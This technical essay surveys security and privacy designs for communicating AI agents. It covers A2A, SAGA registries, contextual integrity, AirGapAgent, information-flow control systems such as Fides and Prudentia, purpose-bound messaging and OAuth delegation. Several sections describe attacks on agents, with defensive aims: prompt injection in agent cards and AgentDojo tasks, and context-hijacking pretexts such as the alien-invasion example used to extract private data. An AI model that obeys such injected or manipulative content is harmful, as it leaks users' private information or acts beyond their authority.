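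In the A2A protocol, the server mostly determines what an authenticated caller may do. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes some rules that the protocol does set. A server must show callers only the tasks they have permission to see, even if they know another task's identifier. It should give the same answer for a forbidden task as for one that does not exist, so that callers cannot find out which tasks are real.

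An agent can also pause a task to ask for a credential or a person's approval. If the client is an agent working for someone else, it can pause its own task and pass the request to them. The pause grants no authority, and a credential obtained during one pause does not automatically cover later messages in the same task.

Signatures on agent cards address part of the 2025 criticism. An attacker could copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that Alice's agent would send its requests to the attacker. Version 1.0 specifies exactly how to sign a card and check the signature, so Alice's agent can detect the change if it checks. Ghumare stresses that a signature protects the card's integrity but does not establish whether the organisation that signed it should be trusted. A signature also does not help if the publisher itself has put a prompt injection in the card's description.

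The rest of the criticism is mostly correct. A2A still has no standard registry, and Ghumare tells developers with many agents to build or buy their own index. Zhou and Zhang also say that A2A provides standard authentication and coarse scopes, while finer control belongs in mechanisms such as SAGA. Under A2A, Bob's employer could keep a list of permitted callers and allow each of them 300 requests. But the employer would have to build that itself, and Alice's agent could not learn the limit from the card's standard fields. A2A and SAGA can also work together, since the later version of SAGA carries A2A messages inside its own protected channel.

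### A central registry or decentralised identifiers

SAGA's Provider is convenient for Bob because one service finds agents, checks their owners and applies his policy. It also sees who asks to contact whom, though not what they say, and everyone has to trust it to follow the rules. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, two of whom also worked on SAGA, examine what happens if the Provider breaks the rules.

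If Bob blocks Mallory's agent, a compromised Provider can discard the change, tell Bob it was made, and keep giving Mallory's agent keys. It can also register people without verifying them, leak email addresses and passwords, or cut Bob off from agents he wants to hear from. Bob's agent could keep its own copy of the policy and reject Mallory's agent. But Laws and colleagues note that the attacker would still have the address of Bob's agent and a one-time key to use under another identity.

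Their most thorough remedy runs the Provider as a group of machines that must agree on every decision. With 3f + 1 machines, the group gives correct answers even if an attacker controls f of them. But this design handles only about 1% of the original Provider's traffic and does not stop a compromised machine from leaking data. Monitoring by the cloud operator keeps about 95% of the original capacity, and auditing by users keeps about 85%.

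An auditor registers test agents and checks that the Provider treats them correctly, for instance by refusing contact between two agents whose policies forbid it. If the Provider cheats on a share α of requests, each check catches an attack with probability q, and the auditor makes m checks every δ seconds, the expected time to detection is

δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m).

If four checks run every 15 seconds and each always detects cheating on the request it tests, a Provider that cheats on a tenth of requests is caught after about 44 seconds on average. The formula applies only if the Provider treats the auditor like everybody else. A Provider that cheats only to let Mallory's agent reach Bob's would pass every test that other people run, and this case is more worrying for Bob.

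Decentralised identifiers, like those that the Trust Spanning Protocol can use, remove the Provider. Alice's and Bob's agents verify each other's keys directly, so no single service can ignore Bob's policy or record all his contacts. But a cap on requests only works if identities are hard to replace. If Mallory can create identifiers for free, she can send 20 requests under each, or 200 with ten identifiers. Bob could accept only identifiers backed by a credential, such as proof of employment at a known company. He would then depend on whoever issues the credential, although his contacts could use different issuers.

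Laws and colleagues list decentralised identifiers for agents among the proposals that remain largely theoretical, without implementation or measurements. Based on present evidence, a registry is the better way to enforce a numerical limit, at least where the people involved already trust its operator. A company's staff may have that trust, but Alice and Bob work for different organisations and may not agree on a Provider.

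Each organisation could run its own Provider. Syros and colleagues say that SAGA could support several Providers, but in 2025 they had not yet designed the protocols between them. Common standards for identities and tokens are also at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force has approved a request, *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), for a meeting on forming a working group. The group's planned work includes independent identities for agents and tokens limited to specific operations.

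## When may an agent share private content?

Alice's agent needs limits on what it may tell Bob's agent, as well as limits on contact. It has to read the calendar entry for her medical appointment, but as Zhou and Zhang note, permission to read something need not include permission to pass it on. Ordinary access control checks only whether the agent may read the entry. Once the text is in the model's context, the calendar service no longer controls it, and the agent's mail tool can send it like any other text.

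Alice's agent therefore needs some way to decide what it may share.

### Five parameters of a flow

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a test for sharing private content. Her restatement of it, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because health care depends on that flow. A friend who repeats the details of somebody's troubled marriage violates a norm, even if the friend learned them honestly.

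A flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). The table applies them to three messages that Alice's agent might send.

| Parameter | Free hours, to Bob | Reason for a blocked hour, to Bob | Request to move the appointment, to the clinic |
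|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Alice's agent | Alice's agent | Alice's agent |
| Recipient | Bob, whom she is meeting | Bob, whom she is meeting | Her clinic |
| Subject | Alice | Alice and her doctor | Alice and her doctor |
| Type of information | Free and busy times | Health | Health |
| Transmission principle | With Alice's permission, to arrange a meeting | None that fits, since patient and clinic treat it as confidential | In confidence, for her care |
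| Does it fit the norms? | Yes | No | Yes |

Nissenbaum insists on specifying all five, because a description that leaves one out is ambiguous. An agent that followed the rule "Never share health information" could not reschedule the appointment, because the rule doesn't specify a recipient. "Share my calendar with Bob" doesn't specify the type of information, so an agent that followed it could send him everything.

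In this scheme, consent is one transmission principle among many, including "in confidence", "with notice" and "required by law". Nissenbaum uses this to criticise the "notice and choice" approach of websites and apps, under which any practice is acceptable once the user has had a chance to refuse. When Cambridge Analytica obtained data that Facebook had gathered, people objected to who had received the data as well as to the missing consent. Consent is not always necessary, since health officials may need to learn of an infectious disease whether or not the patient agrees.

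Nissenbaum's theory favors existing norms by default, but they can be overridden. She would test a new practice against the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. For example, if patients fear that their records will reach employers, some will lie to their doctors, and health care will work less well for everyone.

The calendar is an easy case because people arranged meetings through assistants long before they had software agents. At the Valencia workshop that Jenkins and colleagues describe, the experts disagreed about harder cases. Some wanted to discard contextual integrity because, they argued, agents work where no settled norms exist yet. Others thought the idea was sound but had to be applied in a new way. An agent that remembers every meeting it has arranged, and uses them all to plan the next one, has no obvious human predecessor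 whose norms it could follow.

Harmless data can also support a harmful inference. In the experts' example, an assistant schedules pet-care deliveries, and its records reveal when a home is empty. If Alice is busy every Tuesday at ten for three months, Bob's agent may guess that she is having treatment, even though each message contained only hours. Her agent can reduce this risk by offering three possible times instead of her whole week. GAAP, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, which might help an agent notice such a pattern.

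### Content with more than one owner

Suppose Bob's agent writes to Alice that Bob cannot meet on Wednesday because he has a job interview with a competitor. Alice's colleague Carol, who wants to join the meeting, asks why Wednesday won't work. Alice controls the mailbox that holds the message, but the information is about Bob, and he supplied it to settle a date. Alice's agent can tell Carol that Bob is unavailable, but it needs Bob's agreement to tell her why.

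Files raise the same problem with more people. The agenda may come with the minutes of an earlier meeting, which name six colleagues whom nobody has asked for consent. Contextual integrity does not require Alice's agent to ask all six. If the minutes record that Carol drafted the budget and that Dan is on sick leave, telling Bob about Carol's work probably fits the norms of working life, but telling him about Dan's leave does not. The agent therefore has to judge the minutes item by item and leave out whatever Bob does not need.

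When an item is essential, somebody has to agree to its release. Jenkins and colleagues call for group consent, which would need a negotiation protocol, but they do not work one out. The closest thing to a working rule comes from information-flow control, which attaches a list of permitted readers to each piece of data. In an example from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), A, B and C may read one source and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read anything derived from both.

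Kolluri and colleagues use this as a security rule, but for group consent it requires unanimity, because each contributor can keep out any reader. The list of permitted readers can only shrink as more people contribute, so a report drawn from ten sources may end up with hardly any. One person who never answers can hold up everyone else. A majority vote would avoid that, but it would let five colleagues release the news of Dan's sick leave against his wishes. Letting each person decide about the items that concern them protects Dan, but it doesn't settle cases where an item, such as the record of a dispute, concerns two people who disagree about sharing it.

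Asking Dan whether he objects may disclose something confidential, because Alice's agent has to tell him that she is meeting Bob. Dan may also have no agent, or may not accept messages from Alice's. A list of readers reflects only the wishes of whoever wrote it. If Alice's employer labels the minutes "all staff and partners", the software will enforce that label correctly even though Dan had no say in it.

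### Minimisation

The simplest technical protection is to keep private data away from the agent that does the talking. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, split the work between two language models. Before any contact with the other side, a model called the minimiser reads the user's task, all the user's data and a general instruction about privacy, and selects what the task needs:

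U_min = M_d(t, U),

where M is the minimiser, d the privacy instruction, t the task and U the user's data. A second model then holds the conversation with access only to U_min. If the other side asks for anything else, the system can refer the request to the user, who may approve that one item.

The order of these steps protects Alice because her minimiser finishes before Bob's agent writes anything, so nothing Bob's agent writes can reach it. If the minimiser passes on only a list of free hours, Bob's agent can't learn about the appointment even if it completely manipulates the second model.

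Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design against an attack they call context hijacking, in which the other side invents circumstances that would justify disclosure. In one example, a restaurant taking a booking claims that invading aliens will attack the Earth unless the agent reveals its user's age. The tests covered tasks such as booking a table or answering a doctor's questions, and used 20 invented people with 26 facts about each. The table shows how many of the appropriate questions each system answered correctly and how much of the private information it protected. The baseline is a single model with access to everything.

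| System | Appropriate questions answered, no attack | Private data protected, no attack | Appropriate questions answered, under attack | Private data protected, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, baseline | 98.9% | 94.4% | 98.2% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4, baseline | 79.6% | 93.8% | 100.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 78.9% | 97.0% | 88.9% | 86.8% |

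With Gemini Ultra, the split makes the attack almost harmless, but it also prevents about one appropriate answer in ten. These figures come from multiple-choice questions on an easier subset of facts and tasks. On the full set, the Gemini Ultra version protected 93.2% of private data under attack, and 84.2% when it had to answer in its own words. Each test was a single question, so the figures do not cover an attacker who keeps trying.

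The minimiser also made mistakes. On the full set, it withheld exercise hours in only 40% of the cases where the task did not call for them, and age in only 50%. It also depended heavily on a clear task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it a broad domain instead of a specific errand, protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack. Alice would therefore be better protected if she wrote "find an hour to meet Bob next week" than "handle my scheduling".

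The percentages also depend on who decides what is private. Gemini Ultra wrote the answer key, and the researchers checked it by hand. It labeled a candidate's holiday preferences appropriate to share at a job interview, with the explanation that the employer might need to plan shifts, but many candidates would disagree. The models all date from early 2024 or before, and newer ones may do better, but the isolation does not depend on the model's quality.

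Minimisation works less well when the agent needs a secret to do its job. Suppose Bob is free only on Tuesday at ten, when Alice already has an appointment. Her agent can't decide whether to offer to move the appointment if it sees only her free hours, because the decision depends on what the appointment is. Alternatively, the agent can have access to the secret and use it in its calculations, but keep it out of its messages.

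### Tracing a calendar entry to an outgoing message

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them whenever the agent tries to act. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called Fides that works this way. Kolluri and colleagues extended Fides into Prudentia. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), is a related design.

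Each piece of data has two labels. One records whether it comes from a trusted source. The other can be a set of permitted readers, written ℓ(x) for data x. Anything the system derives from x and y gets the label

ℓ(x) ∩ ℓ(y),

which contains only the people who may read both. A message that carries data d to a set of recipients R passes the check only if

R ⊆ ℓ(d),

meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader. If Alice's working day runs from nine to five, her Tuesday would go through the system as follows.

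| Step | Data | Permitted readers | May Bob receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar tool returns an entry | Medical appointment, 10–11 | Alice | No |
| The calendar tool returns another entry | Project review, 13–14 | Alice, Carol | No |
| A program works out the free hours | 9–10, 11–13, 14–17 | Alice | No |
| A release rule changes the label | 9–10, 11–13, 14–17 | Alice, Bob | Yes, so the agent sends them |
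| Bob's agent asks what is happening at ten | Medical appointment, 10–11 | Alice | No, so the system blocks the reply |

Alice's free hours in the third row have the same restriction as her medical appointment because the program calculated them from it. Alice has no objection to Bob seeing the hours, but the system cannot determine by itself that the hours, unlike the appointment, are harmless to share. Somebody has to authorise the change of label in the fourth row, which computer scientists call declassification.

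A good release rule is narrow. Alice's might allow the release of only a list of hours, and only to Bob. Fides can make a release depend on the data's format. A separate model with no access to tools reads the hidden entry and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. If the format is a list of hours, the answer can't include a sentence about a clinic. If Bob's agent asks for a copy to be sent to his assistant, the check fails again, because the assistant is not a permitted reader.

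Kolluri and colleagues considered giving Prudentia a general power to ask for declassification but decided against it. They argue that a person should approve individual messages instead, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. This objection applies fully to marking a whole calendar as public for the rest of a task. It applies less to Alice's rule, which already fixes the type of information and the recipient.

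The system must also control what the planning model reads. If that model reads the medical entry, everything it writes afterwards inherits the restriction, and it cannot send Bob even a greeting. These systems therefore store restricted data in variables and show the model only a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. Fides lets the model open a variable when necessary, but then puts tighter limits on what the model may do next.

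The trust label guards against Bob by marking messages from his agent as untrusted. Once the planning model has read one, it needs a person's approval to take a consequential action, such as paying for a room. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse the data, which means marking it as trusted. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, endorsing an email that lists ten jobs replaces ten separate approvals.

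However, Kolluri and colleagues allow a message to send data out if all its recipients are permitted readers or if the agent decided to send it before reading anything untrusted. Under the second condition, Alice's agent could mention the medical appointment in its first message to Bob. The rule is meant to stop attackers from extracting data, and no attacker could have interfered by then. But Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes even when all their data is trustworthy. If Alice wants protection from her own agent's mistakes, the system has to check the list of permitted readers for every message, as the table assumes. She will then have more messages blocked and more questions to answer.

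### What the labels guarantee and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that include prompt injections. Fides stopped every attack in the benchmark when it had suitable policies, but when its policy checks were switched off, attacks succeeded against it, as they did against the other designs. The protection therefore comes from the checks rather than from the model's ability to recognise attacks.

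The guarantee holds only if the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trustworthy, and the labels and policies are correct. If the calendar tool marks Alice's appointment as readable by everyone at Bob's company, Bob will learn about it even though every check works as designed. Explicit secrecy, the formal property that Costa and colleagues use, covers data sent in a message but not what Bob might infer from the agent's choices, for instance if it keeps steering him away from Tuesday mornings.

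AgentDojo tests resistance to attack, so a perfect result does not show that an agent shares only what it should. Measuring how often current agents disclose too much when no one is attacking them requires different tests.

Blocking leaves some tasks unfinished. Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier systems of this kind completed up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo. Better design recovers some of that loss. Under the same strict enforcement, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With enforcement off, the extra machinery for hiding data reduced task completion by 6.3%.

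Kolluri and colleagues think that the 30% figure makes these systems look worse than they are. It compares an agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that, in effect, has someone approving whatever it does. They propose a measure that counts the help:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k human interventions) / (all tasks).

Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without interventions than Fides did, because it tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that the model can avoid plans the system would block. It also reduced total interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. Even a basic version of information-flow control reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

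These counts apply when there is no attack and the person approves each blocked step. In real use, some of those steps will be attacks, and the guarantee then depends on Alice refusing those.

Restrictions can also disappear between one component and the next. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this correctly, then issues the agent a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and delivers whatever the agent sends, to anyone. To rule this out, they require

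α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧,

where P is the policy the user approved, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, ℰ gives every effect those controls allow, α translates the effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is what the policy permits. In words, the controls may allow nothing that the policy forbids. The condition can hold inside Alice's own system. Bob's agent runs on Bob's, where her labels have no effect unless his software honours them.

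### Limits on use after sharing

The five parameters describe how information moves, but not what the recipient does with it. Nissenbaum says her colleague Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, and that she is increasingly persuaded. One of her reasons is that a company can avoid strict conditions on a data transfer by buying the company that holds the data.

*End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) proposes attaching conditions on use to the message itself. Chapman published it in August as an Internet-Draft, written as an extension to A2A. It is one person's submission, not a standard, and it expires in February 2027 unless he renews it. His company, Qwixl, has working software that runs on a small public network.

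Under the draft, Alice's agent would put her free hours in a signed envelope called a Governed Object, along with a purpose (such as `coordination:proposal`) and an expiry time. The agent would send the envelope through an encrypted session that only the two agents can read. The services that relay it would learn which agents are talking, when, and how much they send.

Bob's agent must then make six checks, in order, before it uses the contents. It confirms that the envelope has the right structure, that the signature is valid, and that the signer is the party that sent the envelope through the session. It rejects an envelope that has expired or that it has accepted before. Finally, it compares the purpose with a list that Bob's side has drawn up for the current task. The draft also forbids Bob's agent to use the data for any other purpose. The agent may not keep the data after the expiry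 time unless a separate legal duty requires it to.

The purposes are rather coarse. Chapman says they identify the kind of object, and the five he proposes to register first all concern payments. Bob's agent can learn from `coordination:proposal` that it has received a proposal, but not whether it may keep Alice's free hours to plan a second meeting.

The draft lets a sender set a message's expiry as a lifetime in seconds, a fixed date or both. Qwixl's software used to follow the date if there was one, so a sender could add a distant date to a short-lived message and keep it valid indefinitely. Checking the signature did not reveal the problem, because the signature covered both values. Chapman found it by writing test cases from the specification instead of the code, and the draft now requires software to apply the earlier limit.

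Even if Alice's software works correctly, it cannot make Bob's agent obey the limits she sets on a message. Chapman acknowledges that a recipient that has decrypted a message can ignore its purpose and expiry time.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The services that relay the message cannot read it | Encryption |
| The message came from the holder of a particular key, and nobody has changed it | Signature |
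| The sender attached this purpose and this expiry time | Signature |
| Bob's agent used the hours only to arrange the meeting | Bob's conduct |
| Bob's agent deleted the hours on time | Bob's conduct |
| Bob's agent told nobody else | Bob's conduct |

Chapman's claim that the signed record "converts an undetectable breach into an attributable one" seems too strong. The signature belongs to Alice's agent, so it proves which terms she set, but not that Bob's agent received or agreed to them. If Bob copies her free hours into another system, nothing in the draft alerts her. If she found out some other way, the record would help her show that he knew the terms, and it would help more if Bob's agent had signed a receipt. EU data protection law already requires organisations to hold personal data for specified purposes and no longer than necessary. A signed purpose states those limits in a form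 software can act on, though Chapman does not claim that this amounts to compliance.

Chapman mentions two possible ways to set stronger technical limits, decryption keys tied to a purpose and hardware that can prove which program is handling the data, but leaves both outside the draft. Alice could use such hardware to confirm that Bob's agent runs software that deletes her hours on Friday, but it could not stop Bob from writing them down before then and keeping them.

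The signature also creates a risk for Alice, because it remains valid after the session ends and anyone can check it without her help. If Bob's agent passes the signed envelope to a stranger, the stranger can verify that the contents came from her agent, whereas a copied line of text would prove very little. Such proof would matter a good deal for the medical appointment, though hardly at all for a list of free hours.

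## How does a person authorise an agent to act?

Before a booking service accepts a room request from Alice's agent, it needs some evidence that Alice gave the agent the authority to book. A token usually provides this evidence. We assume for now that Alice's own agent makes the booking, without a third agent.

### What the log shows

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for exchanging one token for another, describes two ways an agent can act for a person. In impersonation, the agent receives some or all of the person's rights, and its requests to the service are indistinguishable from the person's own. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and its requests show the service that it is acting for the person.

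Suppose the agent books a room for $240 and Alice disputes the charge. The service's log entry for the booking depends on how the agent gained access to the service.

| How the agent gets access | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| It logs in with Alice's password | Alice booked a room |
| It presents an impersonation token | Alice booked a room |
| It presents a delegation token | Alice's calendar agent booked a room for Alice |

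In the first two cases, the service can cite the log as evidence that Alice made the booking herself. It also cannot block the agent without blocking Alice, or set a lower spending limit for agents than for people.

An impersonation token is still safer than a password. Jones and colleagues point out that the token can have a narrow scope, a short life or a single use, while a password opens the whole account. The impersonation may also be visible to the server that issued the token, though the standard doesn't require this. Impersonation is also practical because a service built for human customers can accept such a token without changes.

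A delegation token for Alice's agent might contain the following.

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://rooms.example.com",
  "sub": "alice@company.com",
  "act": { "sub": "calendar-agent" },
  "scope": "bookings:write",
  "exp": 1791381600
}
```

The "sub" field (for subject) names Alice, and "act" (for actor) names her agent. The other fields give the server that issued the token, the service it is for, the permitted operations and the expiry time, here 14:00 UTC on 7 October 2026. The issuing server signs the whole token. Without the "act" field, this would be an impersonation token, and the service would treat the agent as Alice. The standard also allows one "act" field inside another, for when an agent passes work to another agent.

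To get such a token, the agent's software sends the server two other tokens, one representing Alice and one representing the agent. Jones and colleagues note that if it sends only Alice's, delegation is impossible and the server can issue only an impersonation token. Alice's token may carry a "may_act" field that names who is allowed to act for her, and the server can check whether the agent is named there.

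None of this establishes that Alice agreed to anything. The standard applies once software already holds a token representing her, and it doesn't specify how the software got that token.

### From the request to the booking

Alice normally gives her agreement through OAuth, the web standard used in the photo-printing example. The authorisation server logs Alice in and issues tokens. The client is the application requesting access. In this case, it is a scheduling app that runs her agent. A typical authorisation has five steps.

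1. **Request.** The agent tries to book a room, and the service refuses because the app has no valid token. The app sends Alice's browser to the authorisation server, along with its own identifier and the scope it wants, `bookings:write`.
2. **Consent screen.** Alice logs in. The server shows her the name of the app and the scope, and she agrees.
3. **Token.** The server sends her browser back to the app with a short-lived code that works only once. The app then contacts the server directly and exchanges the code for an access token.
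4. **Call.** The app repeats the booking request with the token attached.
5. **Check.** The booking service verifies the signature and confirms that the token is meant for this service, has not expired and covers bookings. It then books the room.

Alice types her password only on the authorisation server's page. The code is more exposed, because it travels through her browser, where another program might intercept it. The app therefore chooses a random value v before the first step and sends the server only

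h = SHA-256(v),

a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover v. When the app redeems the code, it also sends v, and the server checks that v produces the same h. Someone who has stolen the code but doesn't know v can't redeem it.

The token is often a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. A server can instead tie the token to a cryptographic key, so a thief would also need the key.

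The final check shows the booking service only that Alice allowed this app to make bookings. The service has no information about the meeting, the budget or the number of rooms. If the scheduling app runs one agent for calendars and another for expenses, the consent screen doesn't show Alice which of them will use her permission.

### Naming the agent on the consent screen

*OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a 2025 draft by Senarath and Dissanayaka of the software company WSO2, proposes a way to tie Alice's consent to one agent. It adds two items to the steps above. The app's first request includes `requested_actor`, the identifier of the agent that needs access, so the consent screen can show Alice the app, the agent and the scope together. When the app redeems the code, it includes `actor_token`, a credential that authenticates the agent.

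The server checks that the agent Alice approved is the one whose credential the app presents. If she approved her calendar agent and the app presents the expense agent's credential, the server refuses to issue a token. If the agents match, it issues a token that must name the agent in its "act" field. The booking service can then record that name in its log. NHIMG's *OAuth on behalf of for AI agents clarifies delegated identity* advises companies not to rely on ordinary OAuth delegation to attribute an agent's actions unless the agent's identity reaches the audit logs.

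The draft's detailed rules are weaker than its promise of "explicit user consent". The server *may* display a consent screen, and the screen *should* identify the agent. In IETF documents, "may" makes a step optional and "should" allows exceptions, so a server could follow the rules without showing Alice the agent's name.

A name also helps only if Alice recognises it. In the example token from Senarath and Dissanayaka, the agent is called `actor-finance-v1` and has permission to read a user's email and write to the calendar for an hour. Few people could tell from this what the agent will do with their email, and the developer might replace the underlying model without changing the name.

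### Separate tokens for the person, the agent and the permission

In the draft, the server signs a statement that the agent acts for Alice, whereas *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Alice sign it herself. The proposed framework extends OAuth and OpenID Connect. OpenID Connect is the standard behind most "log in with" buttons, and it relies on a company called an OpenID Provider to confirm who a user is. Alice logs in to her provider, registers her agent there and issues the agent a permission. The agent can then present three tokens.

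| Token | What it proves to the booking service | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The provider has authenticated Alice | Whether she has an agent or wants a room |
| Agent-ID token | This is the agent registered under a particular identifier and description | Whether the description is accurate |
| Delegation token | Someone with Alice's signing key gave this agent this permission | Whether Alice read what her software signed |

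The delegation token refers to the other two, for example by including a hash (a short fingerprint) of each. This prevents an agent from attaching Alice's permission to another person's identity or handing it to a different agent. The token should also include an expiry time or an address where the service can check whether Alice has revoked it.

The agent-ID token can list what an agent is unable to do, while an "act" field with a bare identifier does not. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only process text. It produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's token had listed the limitation, the portal could have requested a human review. This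 would work only if someone had described the agent honestly and the portal checked that description.

Because Alice signs the delegation token, the booking service doesn't have to rely on the authorisation server to confirm that she gave permission. But her signature, like the owner's signature in RCAN's format, shows only that something used the signing key. In Alice's case, that would probably be her own software responding to a click.

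South and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Alice may have to sign in again for each service her agent uses. Her provider takes part in every login, so it can track which services the agent uses and build a profile of her. They suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative. These are signed statements an agent can show directly to a service, disclosing only the facts the service needs. But developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already offers, such as renewing and revoking tokens.

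### Permission for one room

Knowing which agent is acting does not limit what it may buy. The scope `bookings:write` is a general permission to make bookings, whereas Alice wanted one room for at most $200. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) standardised a way to request permission that specific. The app sends a structured description of the actions it needs permission for, either instead of a scope or alongside one. Its examples include permission to transfer 45 euros to a named merchant, and permission to read one directory and write to a single file.

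If the booking service had defined a suitable type, Alice's permission might look like this.

```
{
  "type": "room_booking",
  "actions": ["book"],
  "locations": ["https://rooms.example.com"],
  "date": "2026-10-14",
  "rooms": 1,
  "maxPrice": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "200.00" }
}
```

The authorisation server uses these details to ask for Alice's consent and attaches what she approves to the token. The two permissions give different results if the agent then does more than Alice asked.

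| What the agent tries to book | With `bookings:write` | With the detailed permission |
|---|---|---|
| One room on 14 October for $180 | Allowed | Allowed |
| One room on 14 October for $240 | Allowed | Refused |
| Five rooms on 14 October | Allowed | Refused |
| One room on 21 October for $180 | Allowed | Refused |
| A second room on 14 October, in a separate request, for $180 | Allowed | Refused only if the service remembers the first booking |

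The refusal in the last row requires counting, which a token can't do by itself. The other refusals also depend on the booking service reading and applying the details. Lodderstedt and colleagues expect the authorisation server and the service to enforce the consent together.

The details need careful wording, because an app can otherwise ask for more access than it needs. In one example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, an app lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" in a single object, and so requests all four combinations, including permission to change contacts. An app that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects.

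An authorisation server that supports the standard must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise, so it can't silently drop the $200 limit. An older server may drop it, because the original OAuth standard requires servers to ignore unfamiliar parameters. If the app had also asked for `bookings:write`, Alice's agent could then get that general permission without the limit. The app can detect this by checking the response for the granted details, which a server that supports the newer standard must return.

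The bigger obstacle is that every service defines its own types. One may call the limit `maxPrice`, another may accept only an exact price, and a third may not support such requests at all. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard defines no way for an app to look up a service's types, so developers have to agree on them separately. A bank and its regular partners can manage this, but it is much harder for an agent that has only just found the booking service.

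If Alice must approve an exact room at an exact price, the agent has to find the room and then wait for her, whereas a general permission lets it act at once. A ceiling of $200 is a reasonable compromise, because Alice can set it before the agent starts looking.

Someone also has to translate Alice's instructions into fields. South and colleagues suggest that a language model write the formal rule, that the user review and correct it, and that ordinary software enforce it. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write the directories for "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders, and the model produces a rule that excludes "financials2023". They consider natural-language instructions too ambiguous to be the only control. They also prefer rules about resources, such as folders and databases, to rules about tasks, because software can list resources and check access to them reliably.

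The translation can go wrong. "One room, at most $200" could mean $200 before tax or after it, for the whole meeting or for each hour, and Alice might approve `maxPrice` without noticing that it differs from what she meant. South and colleagues concede that users may miss subtle errors and that a prompt injection could make the model write a broader rule than the user intended. They leave tests of how reliably models translate instructions into rules to future work.

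A precise permission may also help Alice in a legal dispute. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for what an agent does if a reasonable outsider would think the agent had permission, even if the agent had none. A booking service that received `bookings:write` could argue that a $240 room looked authorised, but its case would be weaker if the token had a $200 limit. South and colleagues acknowledge that it is still uncertain how courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents. They cite a case in which Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that it wasn't liable for information from its own chatbot.

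### When an employer decides

Alice uses the scheduling app and the booking service at work and signs in to both through her employer. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how the employer's login system can approve the connection between the two services. Developers usually call this Cross App Access.

After Alice signs in through her employer's login system, called the identity provider, the app holds a signed statement of her identity. The app sends this statement to the identity provider and requests access to the booking service on her behalf. The provider checks the request against a policy set by the employer's administrators and may reduce its scope. If the policy allows the request, the provider issues a signed grant addressed to the booking service's authorisation server. The app exchanges this grant for an access token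 and makes the booking.

Alice never sees a consent screen from the booking service. Parecki and colleagues say that the app obtains access "without a direct user-approval step". Depending on the setup, the app may also obtain further grants later, while she is away, without a new sign-in. In the draft's examples, the grant lasts five minutes, but the access token the app gets in exchange lasts a day.

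The record therefore contains the employer's consent. It shows that Alice signed in at some point, that the employer's policy let this app act for its users, and that the booking service accepted the grant under its own rules. It does not show that Alice asked for a room. The scheduling app may have a record of her request to her agent, but Cross App Access does not require anyone to check it.

This may be proper when the employer pays for the booking, because the company has good reason to decide which applications may spend its money. The method also gives administrators more oversight than ordinary OAuth, where two applications can connect without the connection being visible to the identity provider. Employees avoid a long series of consent screens.

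The argument is weaker for Alice's calendar, which includes a medical appointment. An administrator can allow the scheduling app to read every employee's calendar, and that grant will be valid for hers. The employer may control the account, but that does not make it the right party to agree to disclosing the appointment.

Parecki and colleagues also describe uses outside the workplace. In one, a company that runs an application for customers decides that the application may act for those customers at other firms' services, such as analytics or document processing, and the customers see no separate consent screens. Customers might reasonably expect to be asked because, unlike employees, they don't work for the organisation that decides.

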